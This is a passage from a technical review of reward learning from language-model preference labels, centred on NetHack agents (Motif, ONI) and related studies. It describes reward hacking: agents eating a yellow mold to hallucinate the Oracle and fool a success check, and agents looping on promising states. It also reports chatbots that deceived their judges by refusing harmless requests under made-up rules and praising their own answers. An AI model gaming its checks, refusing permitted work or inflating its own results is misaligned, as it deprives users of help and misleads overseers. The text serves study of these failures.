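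None of the NetHack papers reports a test of order. Motif draws its pairs at random, so any message is as likely to come first as second, and a preference for one position doesn't favour any particular event. It does weaken the labels, though. Suppose an annotator would prefer gold to a blank message 95% of the time if order had no influence, but picks the first moment regardless in 40% of comparisons. Gold then wins in

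$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.77$$

of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. If all gaps shrank in the same proportion, Motif's normalisation would undo the damage. But according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two candidates are close in quality, so the reward would lose fine distinctions first. Obvious preferences, such as gold over a wall, would survive.

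The simplest remedy is to have the model compare each pair in both orders. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model for images and text that does this. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, also queried both orders, and discarded pairs on which the model's two answers disagreed. They had GPT-4o-mini compare simulated robot movements, given as lists of coordinates, and checked its labels against the task's own reward. Labels from single queries were right 58.2% of the time, little better than guessing. Discarding the contradictory pairs raised accuracy to 64.8%. The researchers also tried keeping those pairs as ties, but this made the reward model worse.

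Many of the remaining mistakes came from pairs that were hard to judge. In one pair, a robot arm is supposed to press a button, but it drifts upwards in one attempt and back to the left in the other. Tu and colleagues point out that even a person would struggle to say which attempt is better. Early in training, most attempts are this bad. Hard-to-judge pairs are therefore a particular risk for a system like ONI, which labels the agent's own play, whereas Motif's recordings include some competent games from the start.

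To get clearer pairs, Tu and colleagues had the language model write an improved version of the better attempt, then added the two to the data as a pair with the imagined version as the winner. The imagined movement didn't have to be physically possible, because the reward model used it only for comparison. Average label accuracy rose to 72.3%, and the agents did about as well as agents trained on labels from the task's own reward. Accuracy rose because the agent had improved and its attempts were easier to tell apart, not because the annotator had become better at judging them.

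Checking whether Motif's labels depend on the order of the two messages in each pair would need no human judgments. At the speed that Klissarov and colleagues estimate for their largest model, annotating 10,000 pairs again in reverse order would take about seven GPU-hours. But an annotator could pass this test and still be wrong, for example by always preferring the longer message.

### Why a prohibition may have little effect

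The threshold on the scores probably weakens prohibitions, such as the Merchant's warning not to steal, even when the annotator understands them perfectly. An example with invented scores shows how:

1. The annotator follows the description, so moments of theft lose nearly every comparison.
2. The reward model learns this and gives theft a very low score, say −2.0 after normalisation. An uneventful step in the shop gets −0.2 and a sale gets 1.5.
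3. The threshold sets every score below the 85th percentile, or about 1.04, to zero. Theft and the uneventful step now both earn 0, and the sale still earns 1.5.
4. An agent that steals an item and later sells it earns 1.5 in total, as much as an agent that came by the item honestly. Without the threshold, the thief would have earned −0.5.

This is an inference from the formula, and no experiment confirms it, because the NetHack papers don't count thefts or angered gods. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge the general problem when they analyze Motif's lowest-ranked messages: the threshold discards this end of the ranking, "losing semantics in the reward function in order to reduce noise". They also tested different thresholds, but on the game-score task, whose description forbids nothing.

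A prohibition can still have some effect. It stops the forbidden act from earning a reward of its own, which is enough if that reward was the agent's main reason for doing it. Under ONI's opposed goals, for example, a forbidden message earned 0 and a helpful one earned 1, and the agents' behaviour still diverged. The game also punishes some acts itself, since an agent killed by a shopkeeper for stealing earns no further reward. The prohibition fails when the forbidden act is a useful step towards something else the agent is rewarded for, which is also when a designer most needs it to work.

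One possible fix is to set only the middle of the range to zero and keep the lowest scores as penalties, but the bottom of Motif's ranking is too noisy for this. Besides attacks on pets, it contains "Thump!", a message about an unknown command and the harmless swap with the kitten. An agent with these penalties would learn to avoid its kitten. The designer would need better labels for rare bad events, and could perhaps get them by sampling more pairs that contain such events.

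Lin and colleagues avoid the threshold in a different way. They reward the agent for the change in score from one state to the next,

$$r(s_t) = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the reward model's score. If the annotator gives contradictory answers about two states, training pushes their scores together, and moving between them earns almost nothing. Noise therefore fades without a threshold, and a move to a worse state earns a negative reward. In the grid worlds, this worked better in most cases than using the scores directly as rewards.

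It wouldn't restore the Merchant's prohibition, though. In the example, the reward for the theft is −2.0 − (−0.2) = −1.8. On the next step, the message about the theft is gone, so the score returns to −0.2 and the agent receives +1.8, which cancels the penalty. The penalty would last only if the score stayed low, so the observation would have to keep showing that the agent is a thief for as long as that matters. Differences suit lasting states, such as holding a key, better than events that appear only briefly in the text.

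### Labels that come with a reason

A reward model can learn the wrong criterion even when every label is correct. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, using a simulated robot arm that should always handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for the picking task, the larger cube was always red, so size and colour explained the labels equally well. A standard reward model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly while the larger cube stayed red. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 54%.

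Motif's own check could miss some errors because it used a held-out fifth of the labelled pairs, which come from the same recordings as the training data and share its coincidental patterns. For example, if players in the recordings mostly found gold on deep levels, a reward model with access to the level could learn to reward depth when the annotator's preferences depended only on gold, and the held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the mistake.

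Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to the label, such as "the cube is larger". A language encoder turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and a trainable network turns each recorded attempt into a vector $\phi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

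The reward is the product of $\phi$ and a vector for the task, so it splits into two parts as well, $r = r_\parallel + r_\perp$. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the stated reason has to explain the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes $r_\perp$ towards the same value for both attempts, which makes the network less likely to use colour to explain the choice. A further term limits the share of $r_\parallel$ so that $r_\perp$ doesn't vanish.

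Accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours improved considerably:

| Training | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Labels only, one task | 54% |
| Labels only, two tasks together | 60% |
| Labels with reasons, two tasks | 82% |
| The same, with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs | 78% |
| The same, with 16 different wordings of the reason | 87% |
| The same, with 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000 | 91% |

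Reasons didn't help on every task. When the researchers trained on four tasks together, the reward model without reasons was 91% accurate on the pulling task, slightly better than the 86% for the model with reasons. But the picking results show that a correct description isn't enough, because that task's description already included the words "the larger cube".

Motif could collect reasons with almost no extra work, because its annotator already writes out its reasoning, which the method then discards. It is unclear whether those reasons are good enough. Hwang and colleagues generated theirs automatically from the known rules of the simulation and tested the method only in simulation. A language model's reasons can be wrong even when its label is sensible, as with the upward staircase, and training on such a reason might reinforce the mistake.

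### Measuring agreement with a person

Accuracy on single pairs doesn't show whether a reward agrees with a person about whole stretches of play. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, meaning recorded stretches of behaviour, and says which is better. A program then adds up the discounted reward for each trajectory and checks whether the totals give the same order. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it, the coefficient is

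$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, $Q$ the number on which they disagree, $X_0$ the number of ties under the reward only and $Y_0$ the number of ties for the person only. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. If the two agree on 70 pairs and disagree on 20, and the reward alone produces 10 ties, the coefficient is $50/\sqrt{100 \times 90} \approx 0.53$.

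The researchers could use the coefficient to test the argument about prohibitions without training any agents. A player would compare stretches of trading that include a theft with stretches that don't, and the researchers would score the same stretches using the reward with and without the threshold. If the argument is right, the thresholded reward should produce many more ties on these pairs and a lower coefficient.

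A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a good agent, because the agent may do things that none of the recorded trajectories contain. The coefficient also needs enough data to be useful. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used it to filter candidate rewards for a racing game, and tested how well it predicted preferences between the trained agents. It was clearly better than guessing only with about 100 comparisons or more. The main experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little. If the same number holds for NetHack, checking all five MaestroMotif skills would take about 500 human comparisons.

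## What goes wrong when an agent optimises the learned reward?

The best-documented case of reward hacking in the NetHack experiments produced Motif's 30% success rate on the Oracle task, which looked like one of its most impressive results.

### An Oracle on the first level

The Oracle lives more than five levels down. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how their agents were succeeding, they found that the agents almost never went past the first level. The agents had learned this routine instead:

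1. Survive until a yellow mold appears, which can take thousands of turns.
2. Kill the mold and eat its corpse immediately. The corpse makes the character hallucinate.
3. Find another monster and leave it alone, even if it attacks.
4. Stay alive near the monster while its appearance changes. To a hallucinating character, monsters look like creatures from other parts of the game, such as a yeti.
5. Wait until the monster happens to look like the Oracle.

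The task then ended in success, because the program that checks for success only tests whether a nearby character looks like the Oracle.

NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monster, so an agent needs many chances to see the Oracle. If the monster took on one of 400 appearances at random each turn, the probability of seeing the Oracle at least once in 200 turns would be $1 - (399/400)^{200} \approx 0.39$, and killing the monster would end the attempt. Motif's reward model gives kills some of its highest scores, but the agent loses little by forgoing one. With the weights for this task, a success adds $50 \times 10 = 500$ to the agent's total, while a message with a learned reward of 1.2 adds only 0.12.

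The success rate alone would not have exposed the trick, but recording the dungeon level of each success would have. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) mention a similar case in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the reward model by moving between the object and the camera.

### Was the learned reward at fault?

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that an agent misbehaves when it optimises two rewards together but would behave well if it optimised either one alone. Agents trained only on the environment reward did not find the trick. They think the learned reward gave the agent new abilities, which it could use to exploit the environment reward, and that the same could happen with chat agents.

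The reward model's ranking suggests how the agent found this trick. The highest-scoring messages include several that report kills and two that offer a corpse to eat, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" An agent that seeks out these messages gets into many fights and often ends up standing on a corpse. It is therefore much more likely than a beginner to eat a yellow mold by accident, and the large reward for a success would then reinforce whatever led to it. This is how one would expect reinforcement learning to find such a trick, but nobody has traced the steps in the training runs.

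The experiments allow a rough test of where the fault lies:

| Change to the set-up | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| None | Mostly hallucinated the Oracle, with about 30% success |
| No learned reward | Made no meaningful progress |
| A check that rejects success during hallucination | Found the real Oracle, but less often |
| A reworded prompt for the annotator | Went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle |

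Each change stopped the trick, so the trick depended on both the faulty check and this particular learned reward. But the check was the main cause. It gave a hallucinated Oracle the same 50 points as the real one, so a perfect maximiser of the environment reward would also have hallucinated whenever this was quicker or safer than going down. Agents without the learned reward avoided the trick only because they hardly ever earned the environment reward at all, so their failure doesn't show that the environment reward is harmless on its own. With the check repaired, the same learned reward helped agents do what the designers wanted.

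Misalignment by composition is possible in principle, even if the Oracle case is a poor example of it. Suppose an agent can choose among three behaviours, with these invented rewards:

| Behaviour | Reward A | Reward B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless behaviour 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Harmless behaviour 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful behaviour | 7 | 7 | 14 |

An agent that maximises either reward alone is harmless, but one that maximises their sum does harm. In the Oracle task, however, the harmful behaviour already earned the maximum environment reward. A cleaner experiment would start some games next to a yellow mold and train an agent on the environment reward alone. If that agent also learned to hallucinate the Oracle, the combination of rewards would not be the cause.

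The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues leads to the same conclusion about the check. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Suppose one policy finds the real Oracle in 10% of games, and another never finds it but hallucinates it in 30%. The check scores the second policy higher, but the designer prefers the first, so the check and the designer's goal are a hackable pair whatever the learned reward is.

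*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently, as a trained policy earning less true reward than some base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Whether the Oracle case qualifies depends on the base policy. The hallucinating agents did no worse than agents trained on the environment reward alone, which practically never found the real Oracle, but they did much worse than agents trained using the reworded prompt.

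### How rewording the prompt changed the behaviour

The reworded prompt was meant to set the same task as the original. It calls the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and replaces "progress" towards the goal with "improvement". It also instructs the annotator to state the obvious effect of each message and comment on its own uncertainty.

With the new wording, agents learned to go down the dungeon to find the Oracle. On the game-score task, Klissarov and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts, whether or not the agents also received the environment reward.

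They explain this by the number of behaviours that count as success. An agent can raise its score by fighting, collecting gold or descending. If the new wording makes corpses slightly less valuable and staircases slightly more so, the agent may lose some points from fighting but gain others from descending. The Oracle task gives its reward only once, and an agent will probably repeat whichever route to the reward it discovers first. A small change in the learned reward could determine which route that is. Comparing how the two reward models rank messages about corpses and stairs could test this explanation, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report this comparison.

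A designer who read the two prompts side by side could not have predicted which one would lead to the trick, so it would be safer to train agents with several wordings and watch how they play. If they reach the same goal in very different ways, the success check probably accepts something it shouldn't. This requires a new set of labels for each wording. Choosing the better wording is a fragile fix, because the trick still earns reward and another training run might find it. Repairing the success check removes that reward.

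### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

Motif's agents got stuck in endless loops when the researchers removed the count that reduces the reward for repeated messages. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the annotator's preferences and the agent's available commands. The annotator favours attempts to interact with armour and weapons, which is a standard strategy for human NetHack players. But the score task doesn't include the commands needed to use these items, so the agents kept attempting interactions they couldn't complete.

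There is a more general reason why a learned reward can cause loops. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, start from the observation that people's choices often depend on what they expect to happen next. Suppose an annotator prefers state $s_1$ to state $s_2$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(s_1) - V(s_2))}},$$

where $V$ is a good player's value function. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with the reward model's scores in place of $V$. The scores that fit the labels best are therefore $V(s)$ plus a constant. The reward model has learned how promising each state is, and the agent then collects this number as if it were an achievement. Rewards that anticipate progress probably help Motif's agents learn, but the same property makes it profitable to linger in promising situations.

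Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how bad the result can be. An agent waits in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, and at each step has a small chance of reaching a gateway. The gateway costs 1 point per step, and the agent can either stay there or move on to a goal worth $M$ points. From the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. Take a 1% chance of reaching the gateway and a goal worth 20 points. A full cycle then lasts 102 steps on average and earns $20 - 1 = 19$ points. Now suppose the learned reward gives the gateway +1 instead of −1, and is otherwise correct:

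| Behaviour | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on to the goal every time | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stays at the gateway | 1 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward stays at the gateway forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. The researchers prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect in their example, if the goal is valuable enough and the gateway is hard enough to reach. They expect the same problem in other environments where the agent can't visit the real goal often but can easily return to a promising state that earns little.

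In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe agents from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward assigned value to that position in itself.

Motif's count removes most of the agent's incentive to stay at the gateway, because the reward there would shrink quickly.

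Rewarding changes in value, as described earlier, would also give the agent less reward for lingering. A related method rewards each action according to how close it comes to the best one available. In theory this leaves the best policy unchanged. But Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues in which agents performed poorly when the learned reward only approximated this quantity, and a reward learned from a language model's labels will always be an approximation. Listing the agent's available commands in the annotator's prompt might be a simpler way to address the loops over armour and weapons.

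### Why labels made in advance can fail

In their 2024 experiments, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the count with an instruction to the annotator to avoid repetitive sequences. This worked only when the annotator kept labelling new play during training and the reward model had some history as input.

The reward model needs history because it can't distinguish a repeated event from a new one using only the current observation. No annotator prompt can change this. Even if the annotator correctly rejects every repetitive sequence, a reward model without history can't represent the repetition.

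The collapse with labels made in advance is harder to explain. Klissarov and colleagues think the likely cause is how often the policy changes during training. The content of the recordings probably matters too. A reward model can learn to penalise repetition only from examples of it, and ordinary play contains few examples of the loops an agent finds when it seeks reward. If the annotator labels the agent's own play during training, a new loop soon appears in the comparisons, and the updated reward model can give it a lower score. ONI also labels during training, so it could in principle correct a reward in the same way.

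Motif also labels everything in advance, but it doesn't have to learn that repetition is bad, so it did not collapse. The count runs while the agent plays and applies to any loop, including loops nobody has recorded. The labels only have to rank single messages, and most messages an agent sees early in the game already appear in the recordings.

The 2024 experiment would be hard to repeat exactly. The paper's appendix includes a prompt for labelling during training, but it is identical to the ordinary NetHack prompt and contains no instruction about repetition.

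Chatbot developers have a similar problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a chatbot's answers gradually stop resembling the answers its reward model learned from. The reward model becomes inaccurate, and its scores keep rising while the chatbot's behaviour moves away from what people prefer, which is called over-optimisation. The paper's remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels but give more weight to examples that are typical of the chatbot's current answers. For instance, if a kind of answer makes up 1% of the old data and 10% of the current output, each old example of that kind would count ten times.

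This remedy would be attractive for Motif because it needs no new labels. But if a loop never occurs in the recordings, there is no example of it to give more weight to. Motif's recordings also leave out the player's actions, so it would be difficult to calculate how likely the current policy is to produce each recorded moment.

### Why undeserved rewards do more harm than missed ones

A reward model can reward something that doesn't deserve it (a false positive) or fail to reward something that does (a false negative). Motif has at least one likely false positive, the message "It's a wall.", which is among its highest-scoring messages, alongside those for finding hidden doors and going down stairs.

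False positives probably do more damage than false negatives, because an agent searches for high scores. If ten different events deserve a reward and the reward model misses three, the agent can still learn from the other seven. But if the reward model rewards one useless event that the agent can trigger at any time, the agent may learn to trigger only that event.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this with an accurate reward that they damaged on purpose. In one version, they removed the reward from a percentage of the subgoals. In the other, they kept all the correct rewards and added a small, one-off reward of 0.1 in a percentage of places on the map. The added rewards hurt the agents more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a map has far more places than subgoals, so the same percentage produces many more false positives than false negatives.

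The researchers also give a theoretical argument for the result. They treat the reward as an estimate of a state's value, as in the method for shortening an agent's planning horizon described earlier. If the estimate never exceeds the true value, it can mislead the agent only by a limited amount. This limit still holds when the reward has false negatives, but a single overestimate can break it.

False positives were common in practice too. Huang and colleagues used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to reward agents when their behaviour resembled an instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards even for falling off cliffs. The similarity score also stayed high when the researchers negated an instruction by putting "do not" in front of it.

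To reduce the problem, they gave the agent a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity passed a threshold set on examples known to be correct. They also subtracted an amount that grew with how often the model reported success, so frequent rewards counted for less. The table shows the agents' scores in three games for one of their two reward models:

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
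|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity to the instruction | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, with the remedy | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity, with the remedy and the novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents with the uncorrected reward did worse than agents with no added reward in all three games. In two of the games, agents with both the remedy and the novelty bonus did better than agents with the bonus alone. In Crafter, a survival game, every agent with a similarity reward did worse than the agents without one, so the remedy doesn't always make a bad reward worth using.

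Motif already contains similar protections. Its threshold sets doubtful scores to zero, and its count limits how much reward an agent can get from any one false positive, such as walking into walls. But Motif sets its threshold at a percentile of the scores for all recorded moments, without checking that the moments scoring above it deserve a reward.

The results may not apply fully to Motif, whose rewards come from comparing texts. Huang and colleagues also warn that they chose tasks with extremely rare rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They accept that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help an agent explore.

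More recent work with robots finds both false positives and false negatives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated nut-assembly task in which a vision-language model often reported success too early. The robot learned to exploit these reports and could not solve the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer. The paper treats false negatives as serious too, because they weaken the signal the robot learns from.

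### When the learned score rises and the behaviour gets worse

An agent can improve for a long time before it starts to exploit errors in its reward. Skalse and colleagues report that several researchers have seen the true reward and its learned or hand-written substitute rise together at first, before the true reward suddenly collapses while the substitute keeps rising. They cite a study by Pan and colleagues that built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

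*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured the pattern with labels from a language model, in a set-up that resembles Motif's. The standard of quality was a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers to users' requests from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained chatbots to get high scores from the smaller judges and had the large model evaluate the results.

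Most chatbots eventually got close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. When the training judge gave a score without reasoning first, the large judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Bigger training judges of this kind delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The standard penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot didn't prevent it either.

The judges' accuracy on new examples was a poor guide to what would happen:

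| Judge that trained the chatbot | Agreement with the large judge (100 is perfect) | Result according to the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned without the large judge's examples | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning learned from the large judge's examples | 85.9 | Very high scores |

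When the researchers read the answers behind this apparent success, they found that the chatbot was deceiving the large judge as well. It refused harmless requests, justified the refusals with made-up rules, and praised its own answers. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to target this behaviour didn't help. The chatbot also deceived GPT-4.1, which preferred its creative writing to that of a much stronger system about 90% of the time. The overall pattern was the same when judges compared answers instead of scoring them. A judge that compared answers without reasoning agreed with the large judge on 90% of pairs, but the chatbot trained with it still engaged in severe reward hacking.

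These results suggest that a low loss on held-out pairs, Motif's check on its reward model, is a poor guide to how well the reward will work once an agent optimises it. But a NetHack agent has far fewer ways to exploit its reward than a chatbot, which can write any text for its judge to read. The NetHack agent can mostly only choose which of the game's own messages to trigger. Motif's results on the score task also suggest that over-optimisation had not ruined its agents by the end of training.

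A reward that an agent can never exploit is too much to hope for in theory. The expected total reward of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore favours one direction of change in these visit counts. If two reward functions favour different directions, some change in behaviour raises one total and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal.

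Skalse and colleagues show that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. Simplified rewards can also be safe when the agent has only a few options. They give the example of a robot that can clean three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot is rewarded for only two of the rooms, it never has a reason to choose a worse result over a better one. If it is rewarded for only the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would rather have those two cleaned. As a rule of thumb, the details a designer leaves out should matter less in total than any single detail that remains.

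The Merchant's reward may break this rule, because the threshold discards the low score for a theft but keeps the reward for a sale. To find out whether agents exploit this, a researcher would have to count thefts directly from the game's internal state, which requires some of the programming the method was supposed to avoid. But a program that counts thefts after training is easier to write than a reward function, because it doesn't have to guide the agent's learning and the agent isn't trained to optimise the count.

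## How do comparisons fare against other ways of using a language model?

A designer with a language model and a one-sentence description of a skill has alternatives to collecting comparisons. The model could score each moment, write the reward function as a program, or turn texts into numbers so that a formula can measure how similar the texts are. It could also choose the agent's actions, which would make a reward function unnecessary.

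### What each alternative needs

Asking for a score is the simplest option. In their 2024 experiments, Klissarov and colleagues showed a language model a single observation and asked it to rate progress towards the goal from 0 to 5. The model has to apply the same standard in every reply, whereas a comparison only requires it to rank two moments shown side by side. If it gives dull moments 2 out of 5, the agent also earns reward just for staying alive. The designer would then have to subtract a baseline, as Motif does with its learned scores.

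In Text2Reward and Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma and colleagues, the language model writes reward code. According to Zheng and colleagues, the model in this kind of system writes a program that computes the reward from the state of the environment, an agent trains on that reward, and the model revises the program using statistics from the training. For a robot that has to open a drawer, the program might subtract the distance between the gripper and the handle and add the distance that the drawer has moved. Such a program would run almost instantly and be easy to read. But the environment has to supply those distances as variables, and the model needs either the environment's source code or a detailed list of the inputs. Zheng and colleagues say it is unclear how such a program could handle images or free text.

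Similarity rewards rely on an encoder, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. If $c$ is the caption of the current moment and $g$ is the goal, the reward is

$$r = \frac{e(c) \cdot e(g)}{\lVert e(c)\rVert \, \lVert e(g)\rVert},$$

where $e$ is the encoder. The reward is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way. ELLM, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a step in which a language model proposes goals that suit the current situation. That takes a call for every observation, so Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the method before they could try it on NetHack. They replaced the encoder as well. An ordinary sentence encoder cut their system's speed from 28,000 game steps per second to 1,400, even when it could reuse stored embeddings.

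Speed isn't the only weakness. The word-matching reward that they used instead couldn't tell the gold goal from the combat goal.

A language model that acts directly receives the recent history and replies with an action, which a program then carries out. This approach needs no training, but it requires a call to the model for every decision.

| Approach | What the language model produces | What else it needs | How often it runs |
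|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Preference labels | Captions or images, and a small network | On a sample of pairs |
| Scores | A number for each moment | Captions or images | At every step, unless a small network learns to imitate the scores |
| Reward code | A program | Readable state variables | A few times |
| Text similarity | Embeddings | Captions and a written goal | For every new caption |
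| Direct action | Actions | An interface to the controls | At every decision |

### One test in four environments

Klissarov and colleagues compared these approaches in four environments:

- MiniWob-Hard, five web-page tasks on which earlier systems had done badly, such as ticking checkboxes and playing tic-tac-toe
- Wordle, with 200 possible words
- NetHack, measured by the game score
- MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm seen through a camera, with three tasks such as opening a drawer

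Llama 3 judged the text environments, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged the images. In the main comparison neither model had any extra training, and the agents received no environment reward. Each result is an average over 10 training runs.

Comparisons were the only source of reward that worked in all four environments. Direct scores came close on the short web tasks but fell far behind on NetHack. Text similarity did worst overall. Reward code depended on whether the program had readable variables to work with, and the researchers looked at this more closely on MetaWorld:

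| Source of the reward | Information available | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code by GPT-4o | Camera images | 0% |
| Code by GPT-4o | Camera images and expert demonstrations | 79% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | Robot's state variables | 0% |
| Code by Llama 3 70B | State variables and knowledge of how the environment works | 10% |
| Code by GPT-4o | State variables | 5% |
| Code by GPT-4o | State variables and knowledge of how the environment works | 76% |
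| Comparisons by PaliGemma | Camera images | 72% |

The three high figures have standard errors of 6 to 8 points, so they don't show which method is better. But code worked only when GPT-4o wrote it with the help of either demonstrations or expert knowledge, while the comparisons came from a much smaller open model that had neither.

The 72%, however, may reflect extra training that the researchers later gave PaliGemma. Before that training, the model's comparisons led to a success rate of only 15% on one of the three tasks. If the table averages over the same three tasks, the robot would have needed a nearly perfect record on the other two to reach 72%.

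The test probably also put reward code at a disadvantage. In the printed prompts for the three text environments, the researchers ask for code that "will help make progress towards the goal". The prompts don't mention a reward function, and they omit a step central to systems like Eureka, in which the model revises its program after seeing how an agent trained. Comparisons work with less preparation, which is an advantage when nobody can supply state variables, but this doesn't show that they produce better rewards when those variables are available.

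Later work on reward code is consistent with this interpretation. The reward programs in SCALAR, CODE-SHARP and the kitchen experiment by Qian and colleagues worked well when they could refer to ready-made facts or subtasks.

By 2026, language models could run the whole training process themselves. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a GPU and four hours to train movement policies for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid. The models chose the reward function, the training environment and the network design. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview consistently trained the best policies, and newer Claude models did better than older ones.

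On three simpler control tasks, however, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller directly in Python. One exception was a pinball-like task that no model had seen before, where the agent has to keep a ball in the air with flippers. There GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy. Berman and colleagues point out that a model has to get several connected choices right before training works at all, so a failure in this set-up is weak evidence about the reward function in particular. Still, a designer who can use a program as the policy should probably try that before training anything.

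### Why GPT-4o acted badly in 2024

Klissarov and colleagues gave the model that played directly several advantages. It was GPT-4o, a stronger model than the annotators. It saw examples of expert play, reasoned before answering, and criticised and revised its choice. Even so, it did not match agents trained on comparisons except on the web tasks, where an action is something like clicking a named button or typing a word.

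The researchers suspected that the model didn't understand what its actions would do, and tested this with two kinds of multiple-choice question. In one, the model saw the current observation and an action, and had to pick the true next observation over a random one. In the other, it saw two successive observations and had to pick the action that led from the first to the second. Guessing would be right half the time, and the model did relatively poorly on both.

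Asking the model to write out the next observation succeeded 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% on Wordle and never on NetHack.

The written predictions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the next observation depends on a hidden word in Wordle and on dice rolls and unexplored rooms in NetHack. An expert would also get most of these questions wrong. The multiple-choice version is fairer, because a player who knows the game can usually reject a random alternative. Even so, Klissarov and colleagues say that poor understanding of the game can't fully explain the results on Wordle, where the rules fit in a sentence or two.

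This gap between judging and acting is what Motif's premise predicts.

PaliGemma also kept more of its general abilities when trained as a judge than when trained to choose actions. On the robot task with the 15% success rate, training on about 100 captioned images made it a much better judge and barely changed its results on general tests. Training it on expert data to choose actions also improved the robot's performance, but any significant gain erased the model's earlier knowledge. Designers who want to keep a general-purpose model would therefore do better to adapt it as a judge, though those who care only about the robot may not mind the loss.

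### Labelling the agent's own play

Zheng and colleagues built ONI to remove the need for recorded games. The system labels the agent's own experience during training:

1. The policy plays 480 games at once.
2. Captions without a label join a queue. A language model on a separate machine takes the newest one first.
3. The label goes into a table, which grows throughout training.
4. In two of the three variants, a small reward model keeps learning from the stored labels.
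5. The policy trains on whatever reward is available and never waits for the language model.

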